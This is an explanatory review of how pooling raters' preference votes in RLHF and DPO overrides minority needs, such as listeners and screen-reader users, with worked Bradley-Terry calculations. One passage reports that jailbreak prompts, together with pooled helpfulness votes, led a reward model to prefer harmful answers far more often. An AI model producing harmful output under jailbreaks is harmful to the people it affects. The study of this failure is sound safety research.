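PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions but different kinds of candidate answers, so comparing them shows how much the candidates matter. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately different answers, which varied more in content. Some recommended luxury options and others budget ones, for example, so a rater short of money could vote for a budget option.

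Developers can check for this cheaply because comparing candidate answers requires no votes. They could look for pairs that differ in cost, number of steps or reliance on sight, and write some if they find none.

### What pooling does to the votes

Suppose a developer avoids all these losses. The raters include people with the constraint, the prompts are relevant, and one candidate answer suits those people. The developer still has to combine all the raters' votes into one score.

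Take some invented numbers. Readers make up 90% of raters, and they prefer a long, formatted answer to a short one 70% of the time. Listeners make up the other 10%, and they prefer the short answer 90% of the time. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the long answer's share of the votes is:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 64–36 split means a reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. The reward model has no information about who is asking, so it scores the long answer higher by this amount for both readers and listeners.

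The next step widens the gap. How much depends on β, a number that sets the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. A smaller β lets the assistant move further. In direct preference optimisation, whose formula *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the reward gap equals β times the change in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of giving the long answer instead of the short one. Rearranging gives:

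odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap/β)

In theory, RLHF with a separate reward model gives the same result. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds of the long answer after training are exp(5.75), or about 315 to 1, so the assistant gives it 99.7% of the time. Listeners prefer the short answer nine times in ten but get it about three times in a thousand.

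With β at 1, the assistant would reproduce the vote, with odds of 64 to 36. Setting β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so a moderate majority becomes a near-certainty. Reproducing the vote would not help listeners much either, because the assistant would give short answers at random, and most would go to readers.

The same calculation works for other mixes of raters:

| Listeners among raters | Votes for the long answer | Reward gap | Long answer after training |
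|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 30% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |

If listeners are 10% of users, a representative pool lowers the long answer's probability only from 99.98% to 99.7%. With a share s of listeners in the pool, the long answer gets 0.7 − 0.6s of the vote, which falls below half only when s exceeds one third. Beyond that point readers start getting the answer they like less, so recruiting more listeners mostly shifts the disadvantage from listeners to readers.

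The 99.7% is a theoretical limit, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size. Developers usually stop training before reaching that limit, reward models make mistakes, and a real assistant chooses among countless possible answers. Real preferences also vary more than the ones assumed here, since listening to answers shifted people's choices in different directions depending on the question.

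### Counting votes and weighing needs

If a developer has to give everyone the same answer, the long one could still be the best choice, because readers are the large majority. That depends on how much each group gains or loses.

One way to estimate this is to assume that log-odds measure strength of need. A reader's preference for the long answer then has a strength of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a listener's preference for the short one has a strength of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The total benefit is equal when:

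0.85 × (1 − s) = 2.20 × s

This gives a listener share of about 28%. If listeners make up between 28% and 33% of the pool, pooling favours the long answer although the short one would do more good in total. At 10%, pooling still favours the long answer, which would also do more good in total.

The assumption is shaky, though, because log-odds measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Somebody who always picks the answer with nicer wording produces high log-odds but has little at stake. A tired listener who sometimes clicks the wrong button produces lower log-odds but may be unable to use the long answer.

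More generally, if a listener loses k times as much from the long answer as a reader gains, the short answer does more good once listeners exceed 1/(1 + k) of the group. If k is 9, the two answers do equal good when listeners make up 10% of the group, but the votes would be the same if k were 1 or 50.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When hidden context affects people's choices, no method that learns only from comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data.

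Their example is a chatbot that helps US students apply to college, where the hidden context is family income. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant to afford college.

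Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Strong needs get too little weight because Borda count uses an answer's position in each person's ranking, not how much worse it is than the answer above it. If a listener ranks an answer last, it counts the same whether she finds it slightly tedious or can't use it at all.

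With only two answers, the one with more votes wins, which is why the earlier example flips at one third. The majority's favourite can lose when there are three or more. Suppose 60% of raters rank a long answer first, a plain short answer second and a short answer with a digression third. The other 40% rank the plain short answer first, the one with the digression second and the long answer last. The long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The plain short answer beats the long one 40% of the time but always beats the one with the digression, so it averages 70% and wins.

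Here the minority's preferred answer wins only because the developer happened to include a worse version of the short answer. A worse version of the long answer could have had the opposite effect. The choice of candidates therefore affects how pooling treats a minority as well as what its members can vote for. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can represent any set of scores, so real training will follow Borda count only roughly.

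The same paper tests pooling on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts. Adding the helpfulness choices raised that to 25.1%. The hidden context was the instruction raters had followed, not a disability or a device, but the result shows how pooling can weaken a standard that is clear in part of the data.

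Giving more weight to strong needs is also risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be harmful. People who knew that intensity counted would also have a reason to exaggerate. A developer would need some evidence of need besides the strength of the complaint, such as whether the person could complete the task.

### Length and formatting

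Formatting is one of the clearest norms in preference data. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, with length controlled for. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points.

Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment also disagreed about lists more than about any other feature in the study. They estimate that 18% of these raters preferred paragraphs, assuming that individual tastes follow a bell curve. That group is larger than the hypothetical group of listeners, and using one score for everybody would override its preference in the same way.

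Nobody knows how many of the 18% had a practical reason to prefer prose. Some may have used small screens or had answers read to them, while others may just like it. Their preference also isn't evidence of what blind people need, since screen reader users often want lists.

Chosen answers can be only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, at 956 versus 940 characters in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards longer answers. The earlier formula may explain why. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a 55–45 vote for the longer answer becomes an 88% preference for it after training.

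Reward models can also exaggerate a preference before this last stage. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then compared four reward models' choices with people's. In one pair, they changed a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure to "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

The models' training data favoured jargon slightly. In a sample of it, when only one answer had jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. This tendency became much stronger in the models. On the rewritten pairs, they favoured jargon much more than people did and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. That could matter to anyone with limited reading skills or technical knowledge, like the delivery driver whose savings advice mentioned "CD ladders".

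The human judges were fluent English speakers with approval ratings of at least 99%, and they had passed a test for AI tasks. They may have understood jargon better than many users would, so the comparison may understate the problem.

The results for lists were different. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and people liked structure about as much. The models did not exaggerate this preference, and the norm seems to reflect what most raters wanted.

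Researchers usually call a preference for length a bias and try to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show that this correction can go too far. They had a model pad correct answers to school maths questions from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid this, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above the padded correct one.

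*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar problem with earlier attempts to correct for length, which lowered accuracy overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. A blanket correction replaces one norm with another. It would suit a listener who wants one fact about fish, but could fail somebody with a memory impairment who needs every step spelled out.

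A better correction would require knowing why people chose as they did, which we can rarely tell from their votes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public arena, warns that style is hard to separate from genuine preference and that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on cases where style and human preference conflict. It uses real LMArena votes in which the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. If an arena also recorded voters' devices, researchers could start by checking whether phone users cast an unusually large share of these votes.

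### Do models mirror their raters?

If raters were the main source of a model's norms, a reward model should resemble the people whose choices trained it. Elle (2025) partially tested this in *Reward Model Perspectives* by having seven open reward models score each possible response to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 groups of Americans.

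Some models matched people much better than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The models matched best with people from the South who had less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked consistently high.

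This is surprising if models simply mirror their raters, because most of the early raters who answered surveys had degrees. But Elle compared the models with survey respondents, not with their own raters. The seven models came from five projects, and one model, Starling, learned from AI feedback. The study therefore can't show that any model differs from its own raters, but it does show that it would be unwise to guess a model's opinions from the typical education of a rater.

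The method may also have produced some of the agreement. If a reward model gives every response a similar score, its percentages are nearly even. Groups whose answers were more evenly spread would then seem closest to it, whatever its raters believed. Several such models would therefore rank the groups similarly. Even a real match on opinions would not show that a model met those groups' practical needs.

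On a test of stereotypes, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. The test measured prejudice rather than whether an answer is usable, but both problems could affect the same people. Elle also found that adding descriptions of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the models closer to that group's opinions. If constraints work the same way, telling a reward model that the user is blind may not make it score answers as a blind person would. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and newer models may respond better.

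### Other sources of the norm

Some habits come from other models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the words in AI answers with a placeholder, leaving only the formatting. A classifier still identified which of five chat models had written an answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four base models, which had learned only to predict text, accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most formatting habits therefore seem to develop in later training, which includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

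Sun and colleagues then trained two copies of one base model, one on answers from Meta's Llama and the other on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time, so each had picked up its source's style without any raters. A developer could hire only listeners as raters and still start with an assistant that writes for readers, because it learned from another company's answers.

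The starting model can also limit how much raters' votes change its behavior. In the invented example, the assistant was equally likely to give a long or a short answer at first. If it had given the long one only 1% of the time, the same votes and β would have raised that to about 76%, not 99.7%. Likewise, a model that starts out writing almost only long answers needs stronger votes to change.

Instructions to raters also matter. OpenAI asked its raters for epistemic humility, which apparently produced an assistant that hedged. In the invented example, suppose the pool of raters stayed the same but the guidelines asked for thorough answers, and this raised readers' preference for the long answer from 70% to 80%. The long answer's share of the vote would become 0.8 − 0.7s, where s is the listeners' share of the pool. Listeners would then have to make up 43% of the pool, instead of 33%, to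 change the outcome.

### Has any study followed a constraint from raters to a trained model?

The nearest thing to a full trace of a device constraint is a dataset of listeners' choices. Cho and colleagues used it, along with written instructions, to make two models better suited to speech. To give listeners a meaningful choice, the team had also used a range of instructions to produce candidate responses that varied in how well they suited speech.

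That experiment shows that a constraint can pass from raters into a model when researchers plan for it at every step. The raters were limited to listening because the experiment required it, and the result does not show what happened to any assistant whose developer left listeners out.

A constraint can also drop out when somebody reuses the data. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a Japanese project that translated the opening messages from the same dataset, generated new answers and treated the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer. A scoring procedure seems to have replaced the people who had listened.

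*German4All* (2025), a project on rewriting German text at different reading levels, cites closely related work on disability by Gao, Johnson and colleagues. They evaluated direct preference optimisation as a way to personalise simplified text for people with intellectual disabilities. Their study addresses a specialised writing task and, like the work on speech, starts from a constraint the researchers already had in mind.

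The claim that general assistants have absorbed their raters' lack of constraints therefore rests on three separate findings: some people can't easily do the rating, listeners and readers choose differently, and training on pooled votes favours the larger group. Each is reasonably well supported, but together they don't show how much of a particular assistant's behaviour comes from its rater pool. The developer could find out by retraining the model with and without the choices of a group such as screen reader users, if it had recorded which raters belonged to that group.

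## What does disagreement between raters reveal?

Before training begins, preference datasets often lose the record of who disagreed. Three to five people scored each pair of answers in NVIDIA's public dataset HelpSteer2, but the original release contained only combined scores and left out the pairs that divided raters most. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual scores and found clear disagreement about which answer was better in 24% of pairs. In MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, the figure was 39%.

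Developers need individual raters' scores to see whether a particular group, such as screen reader users, chose differently from everyone else. Even then, the reason for a disagreement can be hard to find, because a rater may go against the majority out of practical need or after clicking the wrong button.

### Why developers take a vote

Voting works well when a question has one right answer and raters sometimes miss it. If three people independently check whether a photo shows a bus, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so voting cuts the error rate by about half.

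The same method can erase a minority's judgement when people need different things. Suppose 10% of a rater pool use screen readers and reject the green-button answer, while everyone else prefers it. If five randomly chosen people judge each pair, 41% of panels will include at least one screen reader user, but only 0.9% will have a majority of them. After voting, the green-button answer wins 99.1% of the time, although only 90% of raters preferred it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap rises from 2.2 to about 4.75.

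The green-button answer would win without the vote too. But the vote also deletes nearly all the evidence that anyone objected.

Projects that try to minimise all variation between raters assume that a single truth exists. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this practice in their work on "crowd truth", which treats the spread of raters' labels as information about the item. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term in its title for differences that arise because people genuinely disagree, the task is subjective or several answers are plausible.

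Majority votes can also produce inconsistent labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran describe how a majority can label one sentence as hate speech and clear a similar one, even though individual raters judged systematically. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". Its argument is strongest for subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, where people differ over what harms or offends them. Whether a blind person can follow an instruction is less subjective, but the answer still varies from user to user.

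A larger panel doesn't remove the problem. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104. The majority disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The experts may have spotted dangers that others missed, but they also write rating guidelines, so their verdicts may partly reflect company policy.

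### What divides raters in preference data

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and looked for the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |

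They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They class disagreements over length, format and technical detail as stylistic and attribute them mainly to taste. But they inferred these causes from the prompts and answers, and some raters may have had practical reasons for their choices, such as reading on a small screen.

Reward models can miss disagreement between raters even when trained on every vote. In MultiPref, when raters agreed on a winner, a model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, on average. That figure was still 66% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favored one answer about as strongly in disputed pairs as in agreed ones, even when trained on each vote separately. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were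 better at identifying disputed pairs.

Finished assistants can be similarly one-sided. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to the team. Even when people were almost evenly split, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. The researchers told the models to recommend a single action, but the models could have chosen differently on each attempt. The study does not show whether pooled preference data caused this consistency.

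### Four reasons for choosing differently

Raters may disagree because someone was careless, the instructions were unclear, someone made up an opinion on the spot, or they need different things from an answer. A single vote looks the same in all four cases, but other data can help to separate them:

| Reason | If the rater sees the pair again | If the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | What a written reason might reveal |
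|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The choice often changes | The choice often changes | Little sign that the rater read both answers |
| Unclear instructions | The choice usually stays the same | The choice usually stays the same | A different understanding of "helpful" |
| An opinion made up on the spot | The choice may change | The choice may change | Whatever consideration came to mind that day |
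| A difference in need | The choice stays the same while the need does | The choice stays the same if both versions meet the need | A specific obstacle, such as an unnamed button |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples from PRISM, where some people happened to rate an identical exchange more than once. One answer only repeated the user's question. The same person scored it 47 one time and 1 another, and the researchers suspect that the person gave the 47 without reading the answer.

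Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no real preference but has to enter a number.

The researchers examined 44 identical exchanges whose scores had changed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because these exchanges were chosen for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole. The researchers judged the causes from the content, without asking the raters. None of their categories covers a person whose circumstances had changed between ratings.

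Repeat ratings are weakest at separating unclear instructions from real needs, because both can produce consistent choices. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning every time. Written reasons or interviews can reveal these different interpretations. A developer could also clarify the instructions and see whether the disagreement disappears. If the instructions say "choose the answer you could follow on your own device" and a blind rater still rejects the green-button answer, confusion about the task is an unlikely explanation.

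Collecting several ratings from each person also helps. A rater who rejects one answer that relies on colour may have made a mistake, but a rater who rejects nearly all such answers probably has a reason. Developers can see this pattern only if the dataset links each rater's choices, at least through an anonymous number.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build these distinctions into a statistical model of the labels, separating the item's difficulty from the rater's bias and from noise caused by the situation. Their framework allows for one truth that everyone shares or a different truth for each person, and includes a way to check which assumption suits a task. In the bank statement question, a blind rater who votes against the majority looks biased if there is one right answer for everyone, but may be entirely correct about what they need if the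 right answer can differ between people.

Basic checks can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Explaining a choice in writing takes longer, so a developer might request written reasons only for disputed pairs and pay raters for the extra time.

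### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers could respond to inconsistency by dropping the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

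The second figure, 13.19 points, is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated verdicts from panels of five people. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some verdicts would probably change with any new set of raters, because a small shift is enough when opinion is almost evenly split. Repeating the test with randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals to expect by chance. The result does show that a decision about data quality can change the labels, so developers should check its effects before applying it.

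The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. For each person, the researchers calculated how much ratings varied within a theme, such as harm to animals, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A high result can mean that someone rated similar requests erratically, or that they distinguished carefully between teasing a cat and torturing one. Someone who rated both as extremely harmful would look more consistent.

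Ghafouri and colleagues found other evidence of erratic ratings. For example, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But they leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model. The more consistent raters considered requests more harmful on average, but that doesn't prove they were right.

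### When inconsistency has a cause

Repeating identical pairs tests consistency more directly, but it can penalise people whose condition varies. For example, a rater with chronic fatigue might pick the longer of two answers 90% of the time on good days and the shorter one 90% of the time on bad days. If half her days are bad and she compares the same answers on two different days, her choices will match 50% of the time, the same as if she chose at random.

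If a developer knew which of a rater's days were bad and compared days of the same kind, the rater's choices would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Her ratings contain useful information about what suits a tired reader and what suits a rested one, but a filter based only on her choices would discard it.

A badly designed rating page can lead people to record the wrong choice, for example when a screen reader encounters an unlabelled button, a tremor causes a misclick, or voice software mishears a command. Developers have good reason to keep these errors out of the training data, but if they remove the rater without fixing the page, it can cause the same errors for other raters.

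Speed checks raise similar questions. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues checked how often each rater finished in less than a half, a third or a quarter of the two-minute median, and whether anyone gave every conversation the same label. After a manual review, they removed 19 of the 123 raters. These checks wouldn't penalise a slow reader, but they might flag an experienced screen reader user who listens at high speed and rejects an answer as soon as it mentions a green button.

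The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from mistakes, poor task design and low-quality items. The dataset doesn't record disability, so their results can't show whether the filter unfairly removed disabled people.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms. Income, age, education, gender, race, politics and several psychological measures explained little or none of it. The income result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that their filter would not mainly remove poorer people. But the analysis covered only 97 raters, so it could have missed small effects, and it did not include disability, tiredness or device.

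Ghafouri and colleagues warn that strict thresholds can discard valid judgements along with noise. A developer could reduce that risk by checking whom a filter would remove before applying it. If the filter would exclude 10% of raters overall but 40% of those using assistive technology, the developer should test the rating page next.

### The state a rater is in

A rater's judgement may also change with their mood, stress or attention. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that developers audit preference data for these effects. It defines "rater state shift" as a systematic, lasting change in a rater's state during the work, shaped by working conditions and outside pressures. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements may shift in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel the effect.

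Even a modest shift in ratings could matter. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a reassuring answer. A 50–50 split then becomes 53–47 in favor of that answer, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of long and short answers, an assistant that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the reassuring one about 77% of the time.

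Shared conditions also make a large pool less informative than it looks. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group correlate at 0.1, their ratings provide about as much evidence as those of 48 independent raters.

All these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a framework for testing it, but have not measured any rater's state. They predict that people under sustained distress will increasingly favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Testing this directly would require records that companies rarely publish, such as what each person had read, how long they had worked, and when they took breaks. Their planned pilot would examine answers from three versions of one open model, and they say it could not show that raters' states caused any differences.

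The proposal concerns psychological strain, but pain, fatigue and interruptions could plausibly affect ratings too. Whether a developer should correct for these effects depends on the users. If exhausting shifts make raters careless about factual errors, that harms everyone, but if tired raters prefer shorter instructions, their ratings may be useful evidence of what tired users need.

A short question at the start of each session could record how tired a rater feels. But raters would need to trust that they wouldn't lose work because of their answer, and many disabled crowdworkers already choose not to tell the people who pay them about their condition.

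### How much demographics predict

The age, gender and education data a developer already has can't simply replace such questions, because those labels turn out to be poor guides to individuals. If 60% of older people prefer an answer and 50% of younger people do, the groups differ, but guessing from age would still be wrong for 40% of the older people. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

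In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information improves predictions of how individual people rate the toxicity of online comments. They used 111,780 judgements from 5,002 people, and their basic model learned from these people's past ratings. They added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared them with components for randomly assigned groups. Predictions for women had an F1 score of 62.2 out of 100 with the basic model, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

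The basic model already had each person's ratings of other comments, so demographics might still help when a developer has no past ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 2,614 people and five tasks, such as judging politeness or offensiveness. When the model had a person's other ratings, adding age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and adding the person's ID number improved them much more. When it had none of a person's ratings, the demographic details made almost no difference.

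The small improvement came mainly from people with unusual combinations of traits. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him, so the model can learn how he rates without learning anything about other people like him.

Other studies have reached different conclusions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that demographic information predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on the dataset's characteristics. Their own raters all lived in the US, and none of the five tasks involved choosing the more helpful of two answers.

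Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the models' advice with that of 550 people, who made about 23,000 choices. The participants' answers were also similar across demographic groups. Men and women each chose the more assertive option 49% of the time. People aged 18 to 34 chose it 51% of the time, and those aged 55 or over 48%. Most participants were from the US or the UK.

But these averages can hide opposite choices. Suppose one group recommends confronting a rude colleague but not a rude neighbour, and another group recommends the reverse. Both groups choose the assertive option half the time, although they disagree about both situations. Taubenfeld and colleagues' averages show that no group was much more assertive overall, but not whether the groups agreed on particular dilemmas.

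### Would disability, device or income predict more?

None of these studies tested whether a person's disability or device predicts which answer they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues included income, but they used it to predict inconsistency rather than preference.

There is some reason to expect practical constraints to predict raters' judgments better than age or gender do, at least for certain prompts. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the content concerns those groups. They cite a study in which LGBTQ people tended to find homophobic comments more toxic than other raters did. Their 2025 paper describes work on sexist language that found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. Using a screen reader is directly related to whether someone can follow "click the green button", but has no obvious connection to which of two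 poems they prefer.

A test that averages over all prompts could miss a large effect on some of them. Suppose that when one answer in a pair relies on colour, 90% of sighted raters and 10% of screen reader users choose it, but the two groups choose alike on all other pairs. If 5% of the pairs in the dataset include such an answer, the groups differ by 80 percentage points on those pairs but only 4 points overall. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listening instead of reading also had an effect that varied by prompt.

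Researchers would also need to record each rater's specific constraint, because broad categories such as "disabled" or "uses a phone" group together people with different needs. In the budget example, researchers could distinguish the courier from the salaried rater by asking whether their pay changes from month to month, but not by asking for their average monthly income.

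## Can one model serve users whose needs conflict?

One answer can sometimes meet needs that look opposed. "Choose Download PDF, the green button" gives a blind user a name to listen for and a sighted user a colour to look for, and including both adds only a few words. Other needs do conflict. In the invented example of readers and listeners, each sentence that makes an answer more thorough for readers also takes up more of the listeners' time.

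Pluralistic alignment means training or designing models to serve people whose values or needs differ, instead of one average person. Most of the research concerns values, so its methods need some adapting to fit user constraints.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model faithfully follows a given perspective or attribute, such as a value or the views of a group. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

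*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer presents the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and changing nothing. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility bases its argument on that priority. A distributional model picks each position as often as the reference population does.

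Limited mobility comes up here as a consideration in a policy debate. But someone with limited mobility who asks for directions across town needs a route without stairs, whatever they think about cars.

When a user has a constraint such as blindness, steering the model to that user's needs usually works best. If 1% of users were blind and a model matched its answers to that share, a blind user would get instructions that work without sight about once in a hundred replies. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this distributional approach for other jobs, such as simulating a population or testing survey questions.

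The Overton form can help when the model has no information about the user and the extra version is short, as with the button. It works badly when each version is long, because a listener may have to hear the readers' version before reaching their own. Such answers have become simpler to produce. An earlier system combined several community-specific models with another that summarised their views, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give a range of views directly.

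Researchers disagree about how to classify personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steering a model towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related field, because predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a model represents disagreement in a population. When a user has a constraint, the individual matters more than the population. A blind user, for example, needs an answer they can use, even if most blind people would have wanted a different one.

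### What a shared policy can achieve

For the readers and listeners discussed earlier, we can use the strength of a preference as a measure of benefit, with the same reservations as before. If the less suitable answer counts as zero, a reader gains 0.85 from getting the long answer, and a listener gains 2.20 from getting the short one.

Suppose the assistant can't tell the groups apart and gives everyone the long answer with probability p. Readers then gain 0.85p on average, and listeners gain 2.20(1 − p). To do as well as possible for the worse-off group, a developer would choose the p that makes these equal:

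0.85p = 2.20(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.72, and both groups gain about 0.61. The table compares this policy with others, assuming listeners make up 10% of users.

| Policy | Long answer given | Readers' benefit | Listeners' benefit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, with β at 0.1 | 99.7% of the time | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Matching the raters' vote | 64% of the time | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
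| Protecting the worse-off group | 72% of the time | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing who is asking | Only to readers | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.98 |

The policy that protects listeners gives them the short answer they need only 28% of the time. That is still enough to bring them level with readers, because each short answer helps them so much.

A different definition of "worse off" reverses the result. If the developer counts what each group loses by not getting its favourite answer, readers lose 0.85(1 − p) and listeners lose 2.20p. Equalising these losses means giving the long answer only 28% of the time. Raters' choices can't settle which definition is right, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gap between two scores, not where zero lies. Counting losses seems fairer if listeners can't use the long answer at all and readers merely find the short one thin, but that is a moral judgement.

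An assistant that knows whether a user is reading or listening avoids the dilemma, because it serves both groups better than any shared policy could serve both at once. Even if it makes some mistakes, both groups do better than under the 72% policy as long as it recognises more than 72% of readers and more than 28% of listeners.

### Finding answers that divide people

A developer with only anonymous votes can still look for signs of conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that return a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, and training fits both to raters' choices:

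P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Wider spreads move the probability towards 50%. The model can't learn the spreads from one pair of answers, because a 64–36 split could come from a small gap with narrow spreads or a large gap with wide ones. It has to learn them from how similar answers fare in many comparisons.

They tried this on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness judgements, 77% when it learned only from harmlessness judgements, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop revealed a hidden context without labels for which instruction each rater had followed.

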